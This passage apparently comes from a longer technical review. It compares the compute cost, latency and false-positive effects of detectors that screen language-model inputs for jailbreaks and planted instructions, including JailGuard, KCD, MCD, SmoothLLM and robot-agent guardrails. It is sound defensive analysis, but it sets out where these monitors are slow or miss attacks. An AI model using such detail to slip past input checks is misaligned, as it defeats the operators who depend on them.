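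Zhang and colleagues also tried the opposite change, sending the variants of 100 attacks to GPT-4o. Each mutator's detection rate rose by 2% to 13%, but GPT-4o cost more than twice as much as GPT-3.5. The test included no harmless inputs, so it doesn't show how the change affected the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues recommend generating the variants' answers with the target model itself.

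They also suggest speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them in one step. They worry that a small model without safety training could make detection worse. This shouldn't happen in the standard form, because the large model's rule for rejecting drafted tokens leaves its output probabilities unchanged. The worry applies only if the detector accepts the small model's text unchecked. The standard form makes each answer faster, but the large model still has to process every variant.

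### A cheap first check

The largest saving comes from running the mutation check on few inputs. If a first check passes 2% of inputs to it, N = 8 adds an average of 0.16 queries per input instead of 8. If the first check passes on 10%, as the small classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues does, the average is 0.8. This also reduces the average wait in the same proportion. A 4-second mutation check run on 2% of inputs adds an average of 0.08 seconds per input, although users who sent those inputs still wait the full 4 seconds.

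If the first check passes 2% of harmless inputs to the second, the combined false positive rate can't exceed 2%. Recall also falls, from 86.1% to 81.8% if the first check catches 95% of attacks.

This arithmetic doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing the first check. An operator who uses JailGuard because it needs no examples of attacks loses that advantage by putting a classifier trained on known attacks in front of it. If hijacking is the main worry, the operator can instead select inputs by source, for example by checking web pages and attachments but not what users type. Checking a random 2% of inputs adds the same 0.16 of a query but catches only 1.7% of attacks, so it is useful for monitoring but not for blocking.

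### Detectors that need only one pass

Some detectors, such as KCD and MCD, use the internal state that the target model already computes. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, LLaVA took 0.638 seconds to process an input. KCD added 0.026 seconds (4.0%), mostly to compress the internal state into a shorter list of numbers. Finding the nearest known examples took 0.004 seconds of that. MCD added 0.036 seconds (5.5%). Both needed less than 0.015 GB of memory, while JailGuard needed 3.95 GB on a different model.

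The percentages look high because the 0.638 seconds don't include writing the answer. If the answer takes another 5 seconds, KCD adds about 0.5% to the total time and MCD about 0.6%. Both can also stop an attack before the model writes anything, which saves the compute for an answer. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, this saves at most 0.1% of the total compute.

Chen and colleagues say their first-token detector adds almost no computation. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to answer a set of harmless prompts without a detector and 396 seconds with this one. GradSafe, which needs an additional forward and backward pass through the model, took 405 seconds, and a perplexity filter took 412. SmoothLLM, which makes ten additional queries per prompt, took 1,568 seconds, about four times as long as running without a detector.

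Generating ten additional full-length answers one after another would have taken 11 times as long as generating one, so SmoothLLM's copies may have run partly in parallel or produced shorter answers. SmoothLLM's running time is the closest thing to a measurement for a detector like JailGuard. If each of JailGuard's eight variants took as long as one of SmoothLLM's ten copies, the total would be about 3.4 times the time without a detector.

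The method that adds almost no time puts an extra sentence in the prompt, so the user gets an answer to the altered version. Its answers had a similarity of 0.74 to the ordinary ones, compared with 0.68 for SmoothLLM. JailGuard answers the original input, so users whose requests pass get the answer they would have got without it.

In their review of safeguards, Wang and colleagues measure *extra delay*, the average response time with the safeguard minus the average without it. They class JailGuard among the safeguards that must wait for the model's answers, and suspect that needing several answers increases the delay.

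An average like this can make a detector with many false alarms look faster than it is, since a flagged request gets no real answer and finishes early. Suppose the check takes 4 seconds and the answer 5. A request that passes then has an extra delay of 4 seconds. If the detector flags 13.8% of harmless requests, the average extra delay across all harmless requests falls to 3.3 seconds, and at the 51.9% FPR from the re-test on Qwen2.5-VL it falls to 1.4 seconds. If the detector flagged everything, the average would be minus 1 second, because every request would end after the 4-second check. Operators should therefore measure the delay on harmless requests that pass.

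The same effect appears in robots controlled by a language model. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran 300 harmless household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner, and compared the time per task with and without a safeguard. Tasks took 0.96 to 1.15 times as long with Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, which each make a single call to a specially trained model. The ratio can fall below 1 because blocked tasks end early. Tasks took 2.67 times as long with MADRA, in which several language model agents debate each instruction. They took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check every action, even though it wrongly stopped 91% of the harmless tasks.

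The researchers also timed the safeguards alone, without the planner and the simulator. The single-call models needed 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, MADRA 9.72 seconds and RoboSafe 22.81 seconds. None of these safeguards compares answers to mutated inputs, but RoboSafe's time suggests that running such a detector inside an agent could also cause long delays. If an agent reads 20 web pages for one task and JailGuard checks each page, the checks require 160 additional answers and add 80 seconds at 4 seconds per check.

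These studies timed different things, so the percentages in the next table are comparable only within each group.

| Detector | What the time covers | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| KCD | LLaVA reading one input | +4.0% |
| MCD | LLaVA reading one input | +5.5% |
| First-token confidence | Llama 2 answering harmless prompts | +0.5% |
| GradSafe | Llama 2 answering harmless prompts | +2.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 2 answering harmless prompts | +4.6% |
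| SmoothLLM, ten queries | Llama 2 answering harmless prompts | +298% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard | Whole robot tasks, including blocked ones | −4% to +15% |
| MADRA | Whole robot tasks, including blocked ones | +167% |
| RoboSafe | Whole robot tasks, including blocked ones | +345% |

The differences between the single-pass detectors are too small to matter to most operators, who can choose among them by error rate. The methods that need several model calls take 2.7 to 4.5 times as long as running the model with no detector, and better engineering would probably narrow that gap but not close it.

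### When several queries are worth paying for

An operator who rents a model and receives only its text can't use KCD, MCD or GradSafe, which need the model's internal states or gradients. The first-token method works if the provider returns token probabilities, as it did when Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5. Without these probabilities, comparing answers is one of the few ways to learn how the target model itself reacts to an input. However, JailGuard's estimate of 1 to 2 seconds per check assumes access to the model's underlying interface. Operators with that much access can often read the internal states as well, and for them the detectors that need less computation are usually the better choice.

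Even a customer without such access can put a separate safety classifier in front of the model, which adds only one small model call. Sending eight queries is easiest to justify for attacks that such a classifier is not meant to flag, especially hijacking attacks that insert a harmless task.

KCD and MCD also need labelled attacks to train on, which an operator may not have if its inputs are of a new kind or the attacks it faces are unlike those in public collections. The operator can use JailGuard in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can save the attacks JailGuard blocks and use them to improve their defenses, though someone has to remove the false alarms first. Once there are enough examples, the operator can train a single-pass detector and use JailGuard's eight queries only for inputs which that detector classifies with low confidence.

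The delay matters much less when no user is waiting. Suppose a company has a model screen 500 job applications overnight and checks each one for planted instructions. With 1,500 input tokens and 250 output tokens per application, the checks would cost about $11 at the assumed prices. If its published false positive rate held for résumés, JailGuard would flag about 70 harmless ones, few enough for a person to read the next day.
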